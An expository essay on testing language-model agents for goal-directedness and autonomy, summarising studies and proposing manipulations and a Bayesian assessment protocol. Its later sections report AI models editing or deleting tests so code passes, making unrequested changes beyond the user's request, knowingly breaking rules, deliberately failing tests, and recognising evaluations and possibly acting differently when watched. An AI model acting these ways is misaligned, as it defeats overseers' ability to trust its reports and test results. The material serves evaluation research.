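Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, with heights between 5 and 10 centimetres. A random pair makes a tower of 15 centimetres on average, and the best pair averages 17. If a model judges heights well enough to average 16.8 but its towers average 16.2, it achieves 1.2 of the 1.8 centimetres it could gain over random choice, so its goal-directedness is about 0.67. A less capable model that can average only 16.2, and does, scores 1 because it does as well as its abilities allow, even though its towers are no taller.

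Everitt and colleagues estimate what a model could do by testing it on each part of the job separately. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a typical error of a tenth of the block's height. Averaging four readings halves the error. The researchers first have the model estimate the height of a single block and record the error. They then simulate thousands of towers built by a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest.

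A second task gives the heights and asks for two towers of nearly equal height, which takes thought but no measuring. A third task also has the model build the towers, while the software replaces a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and sometimes inserts an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. The last task combines all of this with measuring.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* reports tests of eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run in the spring of 2025. No model clearly showed full goal-directedness on the tasks that involved measuring, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, and then continued without taking them.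 GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a given pair of towers, but did no better than the other models when they also had to work out which towers to build.

The models kept roughly the same order across all four tasks, which suggests that the measure captures a lasting difference between them. Longer prompts do not fully explain the shortfall. In one check, the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it do worse.

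It is less clear that a low score shows a lack of effort. A model may fail to see how the parts fit together, although this appeared rare in the logs. Everitt and colleagues also note that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early might then be pursuing that trained goal efficiently while neglecting the one in the prompt. They say they measure only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt. The models they tested are now old, and they left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies.

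### Mirrored grids and useless keys

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the situation more systematically in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a small model from OpenAI, find its way through grids with walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. It made more mistakes on grids that were larger or had more walls. But they found no significant difference in its performance when they mirrored or rotated a grid, or swapped the start and the goal. A model that had merely learned to favour certain moves or layouts would probably have done worse on some of the altered grids.

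They then put a locked door in the way, so that the model first had to fetch a key. It reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, the model took the one with a useless key about two thirds of the time.

The model seems to have pursued the goal while being somewhat prone to distraction, as people can be. One could instead explain the key collecting as a habit, since keys are worth collecting in most games. But a simple habit would predict that the model collected keys in most of the runs where they were useless, and it didn't. It also nearly always reached the goal.

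### Five manipulations

A tester might apply these ideas to the assistant that kept a shop's website working overnight, using a copy of the site so that no customers suffer. Every row of the table except the last assumes that the tester has a particular goal in mind.

| Manipulation | Control | If it pursues a goal | If it repeats a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the usual means | Check that it can use another route when asked | Takes another route to the same result | Retries the blocked step or gives up |
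| Reverse the payoff | Runs with the old payoff | Drops the step that now does harm | Keeps taking that step |
| Reword the instruction | Fresh sessions with the original wording | Aims at the same result | Changes its aim with the wording |
| Interrupt and resume | Uninterrupted runs, and runs without saved notes | Finishes what still needs doing | Starts again or drops the job |
| Give no task | Many fresh copies and several neutral opening texts | Takes up a project and keeps to it despite obstacles | Drifts, or follows hints in the opening text |

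The tester could block the usual means by disabling the command that the assistant normally uses to restart the database, while leaving a second way to restart it. The command should fail rather than be forbidden, because an assistant that gives up after a ban may only be respecting the ban. The tester should also check that the assistant can restart the database the second way when asked to. Otherwise a failure could be due to a lack of skill, which is the confusion that Everitt and colleagues tried to avoid. Their random replacement of actions is a milder form of blocking. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet coped with it about as well in the larger task as when they only had to build.

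Reversing the payoff means making an action that used to help do harm, like the heater that cools the room. On the copied site, restarting the server might make the pages load more slowly. An assistant that wants a working site should stop restarting the server after seeing this a few times. The tester also needs runs in which restarting still helps, because an assistant that stopped restarting there too would not be responding to the reversal.

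A tester can also reverse the monitoring page so that it turns red when the site works and green when it fails. This can help settle whether the assistant has learned to keep the site working or to keep the page green. An assistant that has learned to seek the green light will then leave faults alone or even cause them. The test is fair only if the assistant can load the site itself and see that the page is wrong. Otherwise, even an assistant that has learned to keep the site working would trust the page.

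Rewording the instruction checks whether the goal depends on how someone phrases it. "Make sure customers can reach the shop" should lead to much the same night's work as "Keep the website working". Models can give different answers to the same wording, so the tester needs to run each version repeatedly. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) describes suitable precautions: a new session for every trial, no memory of earlier trials and no hidden instructions. Arghal and colleagues' mirrored grids are a similar test without words.

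It can be hard to change the wording of a prompt without changing the task. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026), AI agents analysed medical data on an exposure that the prompt presented as a vaccine, as alcohol or only as "exposure X". In the vaccine version, the model GLM-5.2 reached an affirmative conclusion in 12 per cent of runs. The figure rose to 28 per cent when the prompt specified which effect to estimate, and to 46 per cent when it also explained which measurements came after the exposure. The data were the same each time, but the clearer prompts brought the results closer to those for the other two labels. Those prompts also gave the model more information about which analysis the researchers wanted, so it was reasonable for its conclusions to change. The gap between the labels is harder to reconcile with the view that the model was simply trying to find out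 what the data showed.

To test resumption, the tester stops the assistant halfway through a repair, gives it an unrelated job such as rewriting product descriptions, and sees whether it goes back to the repair. It may go back only because its notes mention the repair, so the tester should delete that line in some runs. If the assistant still finds the fault and repairs it, it isn't relying only on its to-do list. In other runs, the tester can finish the repair while the assistant is doing the unrelated job. An assistant that wants the site to work should notice that nothing is left to do, while one that follows its list will repair the site again.

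In a test with a harsher interruption, Everitt and colleagues asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks, which fell down partway through. The models could then start again or stop. Those that had scored higher on goal-directedness generally rebuilt more, although the Gemini models did not fit the pattern. Persistence can also be misleading evidence of goal-directedness, since some of the weaker models in the measuring task took reading after reading because they were stuck in a loop.

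### Giving the system nothing to do

In the other four manipulations, someone gives the system a goal. If the tester gives it none, any goal it pursues must come from somewhere else. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2023 study of dialogue by Hong, Levine and Dragan, which found that language models did not aim to accomplish any goal on their own. Those models were much weaker than today's and could only converse, so the finding may not apply to a system with tools, memory and hours to run unsupervised.

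A tester cannot easily remove the task completely. A language model computes nothing until it receives some text, and even "You may do whatever you like" suggests that it should do something. The list of tools is also a hint, since a model with a web browser and a notebook will probably browse and take notes. The tester can vary both the text and the tools and see what stays the same. If most of fifty fresh copies start writing about the same subject whatever the opening text, the model has a stable tendency. To find out whether it is more than a tendency, the tester has to obstruct the activity. If the notebook stops working, a copy with the goal of finishing an essay will look for another way to save it, whereas a copy that was only producing likely text may start on something else.

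Inactivity is harder to interpret. Ferreira calls the question of whether a system should do anything at all in a given situation the "activation problem", and counts deliberately refraining as one possible answer. An assistant that does nothing all night may have no goals, or it may have judged that nothing needed doing. To tell these apart, the tester could introduce something that matters, such as a message that the shop's customer records are open to the public. If the assistant acts on that message but ignores trivial ones, its earlier inactivity looks more like restraint.

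Even a clear result would provide little evidence about autonomy in the strict sense. The fifty copies share their weights, so any goal they all adopt probably comes from training, which leaves open whether trained goals can be a system's own.

### The thermostat's score and the tester's guess

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a thermostat that always switches the heater correctly scores 1 bit per decision if the room is too cold as often as it is too warm. The animal that always finds the food gets the same score. Scores for separate decisions add up, so a thermostat that made a thousand such decisions in a winter could score 1,000 bits. A higher total therefore doesn't show that a system is more of an agent than one that had fewer decisions to make.

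Believers in Dennett's approach can accept this by saying that the thermostat is goal-directed to a small degree and that the score measures evidence, which accumulates. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. Someone who wants to exclude thermostats can add the reversed heater test, which the thermostat fails. Neither answer helps with a thermostat that detects the reversal and corrects for it, which would be easy to build. Adapting to one change that the designer foresaw is weak evidence, so a tester should also use changes that the designer probably didn't foresee.

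The tester also has to guess the goal. A mouse that looks for its mate on a random side will score about zero for seeking cheese, however determined it is to find its mate. MacDermott and colleagues have a version of the measure that searches through many possible goals, but someone still has to choose which features of the world those goals may concern. If the features include the system's own outputs, a system that always responds to the same input in the same way gets the highest possible score, because it can count as wanting to produce exactly what it produces. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very insightful. If the tester leaves out the feature that the system's goal concerns, the score will be too low. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a system has no goals, just as failing to find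 an ability in an animal may only reflect a badly designed experiment.

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that a system's past behavior cannot show exactly what its goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and it might not run if it could only eat the cheese tomorrow. One can always describe its goal in more detail, and several descriptions will fit everything it has done so far. Adding a second mouse makes the problem much harder, because each mouse's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations soon become too large to carry out. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, and shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

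Many of their questions about the mouse suggest good experiments, though. A tester can swap the cheese for another piece, feed the mouse beforehand or lock the cheese away until tomorrow. Each result rules out some descriptions of the goal. There are always more descriptions to test, but that is also true of people. We rarely conclude that a colleague who goes out for coffee has no particular aim just because we don't know whether they would have accepted tea. Rajcic and Søgaard's argument is stronger against anyone who reports a single figure for goal-directedness without saying which goal they tested and which alternatives they compared it with.

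Behavioural tests have another weakness if the system can recognise them. Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with harmful goals could behave well, or fail a test on purpose, when that served those goals. They therefore also examined their model's internal activity, from which they recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map.

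### Choosing a frame of reference

Abel's point about frames of reference applies to experiments too. Choosing a frame means deciding where the system's boundary lies, which variables to use in tracing what caused an action, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own method is relative to the choice of variables.

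A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees behaves exactly as if that were its goal, and a rock behaves as if its goal were to convince everyone that it is a rock. No list of outputs can rule out such goals. Similarly, whether a program that always gives the same response to the same input counts as adaptive depends on whether adapting requires a change in its rule or only a change in its output.

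Changing the situation removes some of this freedom in attributing goals. If the tester asks the broken thermostat for 18 degrees and it still sets the room to 20, one can say that its goal was always 20, but this predicts nothing more than "it is stuck at 20" does. Abel suggests that we could choose between frames by their predictive or explanatory power, as Dennett would. Abel's argument is so far philosophical, without a formal proof or a precise definition of a frame.

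A measurement can be relative to a frame without being arbitrary. A passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured from the train or from the platform, but there is a right answer in each frame. Two people can still disagree about whether a system is an agent when they agree on the boundary and on everything the system did, if one requires a change in the rule and the other accepts a change in the output. They are then using different senses of agency, and further experiments won't settle the disagreement.

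## Carrying out a combined assessment

An assessor can avoid many disputes over definitions by writing down which sense of "agency" they mean before testing begins. It also helps to record in advance anything else that someone could quietly change after seeing the results.

### A protocol

The example in these steps is the assistant that keeps a shop's website working overnight.

1. Write down the claim. "The assistant is an agent" is too vague to test. "The assistant pursues the goal of keeping the website working" claims goal-directedness, and "the assistant has goals that nobody gave it" claims autonomy in the strict sense. The two claims need different evidence.
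2. Fix the unit of assessment. Here it is the model with its scaffold. The assessor records the model's version, the scaffold's code, the tools and all the instructions, and starts again if the developer changes any of them.
3. State what would count against the claim. For example, the assessor might agree to drop the claim of goal-directedness if the assistant keeps restarting the server in more than 5 of 20 runs after restarts have begun to slow the site down. Someone who waits for the results can nearly always think of a goal that fits them.
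4. Choose tests in which an agent and a non-agent would probably behave differently, such as blocking the usual means or reversing the payoff. Add evidence from the system's code and training records, because behaviour alone seldom shows where a goal came from.
5. Add three controls: a scripted bot, a dedicated game engine and a human.
6. Run each test many times with fresh copies, and count every run. Cherep and colleagues warn that inspecting a small sample of logs invites confirmation bias. The people who score the logs should not know which ones come from the controls.
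7. Report a profile, with a separate finding for each sense of agency and a blank wherever nobody ran a test. An assistant might do very well on goal-directedness and show no autonomy at all, and a verdict of "partly an agent" would hide both facts.

The scripted bot follows fixed rules, such as restarting the server whenever a page fails to load. If it passes a test, so could a system that merely repeats a pattern. Any test based on a game should include the game engine as a control for skill. The engine plays superbly but isn't an agent in the strict sense, so if it scores highest, the test probably measures how well a system plays.

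The human works with the same instructions, tools and time limit as the machine. If people fail, the conditions are probably the cause. In the trial of React to This, for instance, the on-screen characters started very few interactions even though a person controlled them all. But the human result should not be the pass mark, because some agents behave quite unlike people.

### Why some results count for more

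Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a system is an agent in the sense being tested. Otherwise it is a mere imitator, which reproduces what agents do without pursuing anything. Let p be this starting probability, a the chance that an agent would produce a certain result, and b the chance that an imitator would. By Bayes' rule, the probability of agency after the result is

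pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the calculation. If agents pass a Turing Test 90 per cent of the time and imitators 80 per cent, a pass raises the probability that a machine is an agent from 20 per cent to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.64), or about 22 per cent. Agents might pass a second test, which reverses the payoff, 80 per cent of the time, and imitators 10 per cent. From the same starting probability, a pass on this reversal test raises the probability to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67 per cent, and a failure lowers it to about 5 per cent. A pass on the reversal test is much stronger evidence, even though agents pass it less often, because the strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the agents' pass rate to the imitators' (a/b), which is 8 for the reversal test and 1.125 for the Turing Test.

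The answer is very sensitive to b. If imitators passed the reversal test 40 per cent of the time, a pass would raise the probability only to 33 per cent. Running the controls can replace such guesses with measurements, since we can estimate a from the human results and b from the scripted bot's results. The bot's results probably underestimate b, because a language model is a far better imitator than a script. A language model trained only to predict text, with no rewards for finishing tasks, would be a fairer comparison.

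The result also depends on the starting probability. A sceptic who began at 5 per cent would be at about 30 per cent after the same pass on the reversal test, and a believer who began at 50 per cent would be at about 89 per cent. The assessor can report the ratio of 8 and let readers apply it to their own starting probabilities.

Multiplying the ratios from several tests is valid only if the results are independent. If the system passed the reversal test again, with a slightly different fault on the website, multiplying 8 by 8 would raise the probability to 94 per cent. But an imitator with the right habit for one fault would probably have it for the other. If 90 per cent of the imitators that passed once passed again, and 95 per cent of the agents did, the second pass would raise the probability only from 67 to 68 per cent.

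Results can also be related because similar judges produced them. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the model's evaluators came largely from its own family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety.) The objection also applies to the next model in the series, Claude Opus 5, because other Claude models both questioned it and scored its behaviour in the automated audit described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

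### Three systems assessed

Suppose someone claims that a chess engine pursues checkmate. When an opponent stops one attack, a strong engine finds another, so it passes a simple version of the blocking test. The assessor could then reverse the payoff by switching to a variant of chess in which the first player to lose all their pieces wins. A human who hears the new rule starts giving pieces away, while an ordinary engine keeps guarding its queen, however many games it loses. The comparison is a little unfair, since the engine has no input through which anyone could explain the rule. The source code is better evidence, because it shows that people defined what counts as winning.

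An assessor might consider the claim that a chatbot with a persona prompt wants people to take it for a human. The unit being assessed has to include the prompt, because GPT-4.5 won most of its games with a persona and lost most of them without one. The aim is written in the prompt, which counts heavily against strict autonomy. To test whether the chatbot pursues the aim at all, a judge could remark halfway through a game that only machines use so much slang. A system trying to seem human should then use less slang, whereas one that is only following style instructions will probably keep using it.

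The chatbot's explanations are poor evidence that it acts for reasons. If asked why it is tired, it may reply that it stayed up revising for an exam. This is a fluent answer to Anscombe's question "Why?", but the model had no exam, so the reason belongs to the character.

The shop assistant is the strongest candidate of the three. Newer models already complete tasks that take people many hours, and some can work out the aim of an unfamiliar game. If the assistant also found a way round a disabled command and stopped restarting the server once restarts did harm, and the scripted bot did neither, there would be strong evidence that the assistant is goal-directed. If training records showed that developers rewarded the assistant for finishing long jobs, it would also be an agent in Butlin's minimal sense.

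Whether such a system acts for reasons is harder to settle. It writes out considerations before it acts, but on Davidson's account those considerations must cause the action. Anthropic found training episodes in which they apparently did not. In one, Claude Opus 5 had to estimate how likely some code was to compile. Its reasoning text repeatedly settled on 0.85, but it answered 0.82 without explanation. In another, it guessed the answer to a puzzle about folding a cube and then described an analysis that did not appear in its reasoning. If editing the reasoning text changes the action, that is evidence that the system acts for reasons in the less demanding sense, but it does not show that the system can reflect on its reasons and endorse them.

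| Sense of agency | Chess engine | Chatbot with a persona prompt | Assistant working for hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering sense | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| Intentional stance | Supported, within ordinary chess | Weak, unless it adapts to the judge's remarks | Supported, and strongly if it passes the manipulations |
| Butlin's minimal sense | Only if it learned from the results of its own play | Depends on how developers rewarded it | Supported if developers rewarded finished long tasks |
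| Acting for reasons | Not supported | Not supported: the reasons are the character's | Open |
| Autonomy in the strict sense | Evidence against | Evidence against | Not supported: the shopkeeper set the goal |

### Models that recognise a test

If a model detects that it is being tested, the assessor may learn only how it behaves in tests. An assistant that leaves customers' records alone because it has detected the test could behave differently in ordinary use.

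Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, had 12 models classify transcripts from a set of 746, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Claude Opus 4.6 would rate the test as more test-like about 89 per cent of the time. The figure for the weakest models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, was 76 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model from each of the three big developers did better than its predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that larger models detect tests better than smaller ones.

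The more worrying figure for agency tests comes from a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues. Li and colleagues report that the same measure reached 95 per cent in that study for transcripts of models working as agents, the kind of transcript an agency test produces. Even so, according to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), the best model in the study did not match a simple human baseline. All these figures are best read as upper limits, because the researchers asked the models directly. They don't show that a model considers whether it is being tested without being asked, or that it changes its behaviour as a result.

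Models sometimes write, unprompted, that they suspect they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests because Claude Haiku 4.5 often stated that the scenarios were tests, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model for the same reason.

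However, a model that doesn't mention being tested may still have recognised the test. Heidari and colleagues could tell tests from real conversations by the internal activity of all six open models they studied, yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's outputs gave no sign that it had recognised a test. Some of the internal difference may reflect style, since benchmark questions don't read like ordinary chats. But when the researchers strengthened the test-like pattern inside the models, several models mentioned tests more often, so the pattern probably doesn't reflect style alone. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 voiced suspicions less often than its recent predecessors, for unclear reasons, and that its internal activity sometimes showed awareness of a grader that the model did not mention.

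Researchers have found mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous episodes when it suspected a test and in 39 per cent when it did not. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obvious danger could make a model both more cautious and more likely to suspect a test. In one episode, a model wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the right answer might be to refuse, but it then followed the instruction to pour a liquid. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, and another that found small effects at most.

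When Anthropic suppressed the internal signs of test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated with misuse somewhat more. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's two possible explanations in *Claude Opus 4.6*. The model may behave better when it thinks it is being tested, or wondering about tests may be part of how it spots misuse, in which case it would do the same in real use.

An assessor can look for the problem by comparing how often the system mentions tests during the assessment and in ordinary use, as *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does for Beam. It also helps to run each manipulation in both a plainly artificial setting and a realistic copy of the shop. If the assistant behaves differently in the two, the artificial result is weak evidence of how it behaves on ordinary nights. Longer tests may help a little. In *SayDo*, models voiced suspicion in 19 per cent of single-exchange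 episodes but only 6 per cent of episodes where they kept steering the robot and seeing the results, though most of the suspicion came from one model.

### Borrowed words, hidden instructions and hopeful judges

Language models learn from text about agents, including people who form and defend plans in novels, diaries and emails, and science-fiction machines that don't want to be switched off. A model can continue such a text without having any plan itself. This problem becomes visible when a system's actions don't match its words. If an assistant says it longs to finish its essay but leaves the file untouched when it has a free hour, the statement probably came from the training text. Tests should therefore score what a system does, preferably in situations so unusual that no one has written a story about them.

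Hidden instructions can make a system that is only following them look as if it has initiative. Van Duijn and colleagues call the harness a "versatile automatic prompt engineer" because it writes prompts for the model as the work proceeds. These prompts don't appear in the finished chat, so the assessor needs the complete text that reached the model. Deleting a suspicious instruction and running the system again will usually show whether that instruction caused the apparent initiative.

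A judge who hopes to find a mind will see signs of one. The assessor can detect this bias by mixing the scripted bot's logs in with the system's, since a hopeful judge will credit the bot with intentions too. Logs from the human control reveal the opposite bias, in judges who are determined to explain such signs away. Cherep and colleagues also cite the psychologist Morgan's rule for animals, that behaviour should not be credited to a higher mental faculty if a lower one could explain it. The rule restrains hopeful judges, but it favours the simpler explanation even when both fit equally well, so the assessor still has to look for evidence that would distinguish between them.

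### Actions that nobody requested

In 2026, AI developers' own agents took actions that nobody had asked for. Such behaviour has an advantage over any test result as evidence, because no tester set it up or hinted at what to do. But it comes without controls, and people notice it because it is striking. According to Anthropic, the more serious cases involving Claude Opus 5 made up fewer than 0.01 per cent of the outputs the company monitored. Anyone who searches a very large number of outputs will find some odd ones, whatever produced them.

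Milder cases are more common and easier to examine. Claude Opus 5 often added fixes, tests and files that users had not requested. In one training episode, a user asked it to explain how a feature worked. While preparing the explanation, it noticed a bug in its own earlier code and wrote, "The user asked for explanation, not changes." It considered asking permission, but fixed the bug anyway, then told the user and offered to undo the change.

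One reading is that the model showed initiative. It found a problem that nobody had mentioned, weighed its options and chose to act. Another is that it pursued a given objective too literally. If training had rewarded working code, a model might keep making code work even when the user wanted only an explanation. Anthropic notes that this episode earned no reward, but rewards in earlier episodes could have produced the habit. The second reading fits some other cases even better, such as when the model edited or deleted tests so that its code would pass them.

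Anthropic favours a given objective as the explanation for the serious cases, which it describes as "aimed at completing the user's task rather than pursuing any independent goal". In June 2026, it gave a similar account of another model, Claude Mythos 5, whose reckless actions were "in service of a user's goals", and added that the model's internal activity suggested awareness that the actions broke the rules. These actions were therefore probably not simple misunderstandings, but breaking a rule knowingly doesn't require a goal of one's own, just as a courier who parks illegally to deliver a parcel on time is still working for the customer.

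To separate the two readings, an assessor could withdraw the task, or let someone else finish it, and see whether the unrequested activity stops, as it should if it served the task. The assessor could also make the activity harm the task, for example by having each extra fix delay the explanation that the user is waiting for. A system that carries on anyway is not acting for the task, but it may be acting from habit, so the assessor should also block the activity and see whether the system finds another way to achieve the same result.

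The most telling evidence would be an assistant pursuing the same project across unrelated jobs. Training would be the obvious explanation if it tidied code for a bank, a school and a shop, but initiative would be much more plausible if it used all three jobs to collect material on one obscure question that no user had raised and no training reward favoured. Anthropic looked for such a pattern in summaries of about one and a half million training episodes and found "no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals". Other Claude models wrote the summaries, which can omit important details, but the sample was large and the result favours the literal reading for this model.

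The literal reading is compatible with agency. A system that pursues an objective further than its user wanted is still pursuing it, which is evidence that it is goal-directed. Wong discusses the view that machines act autonomously but on behalf of people, and observes that even if their agency depends on ours, they would still be able to act. The two readings differ over autonomy in the strict sense, which initiative alone would not establish.
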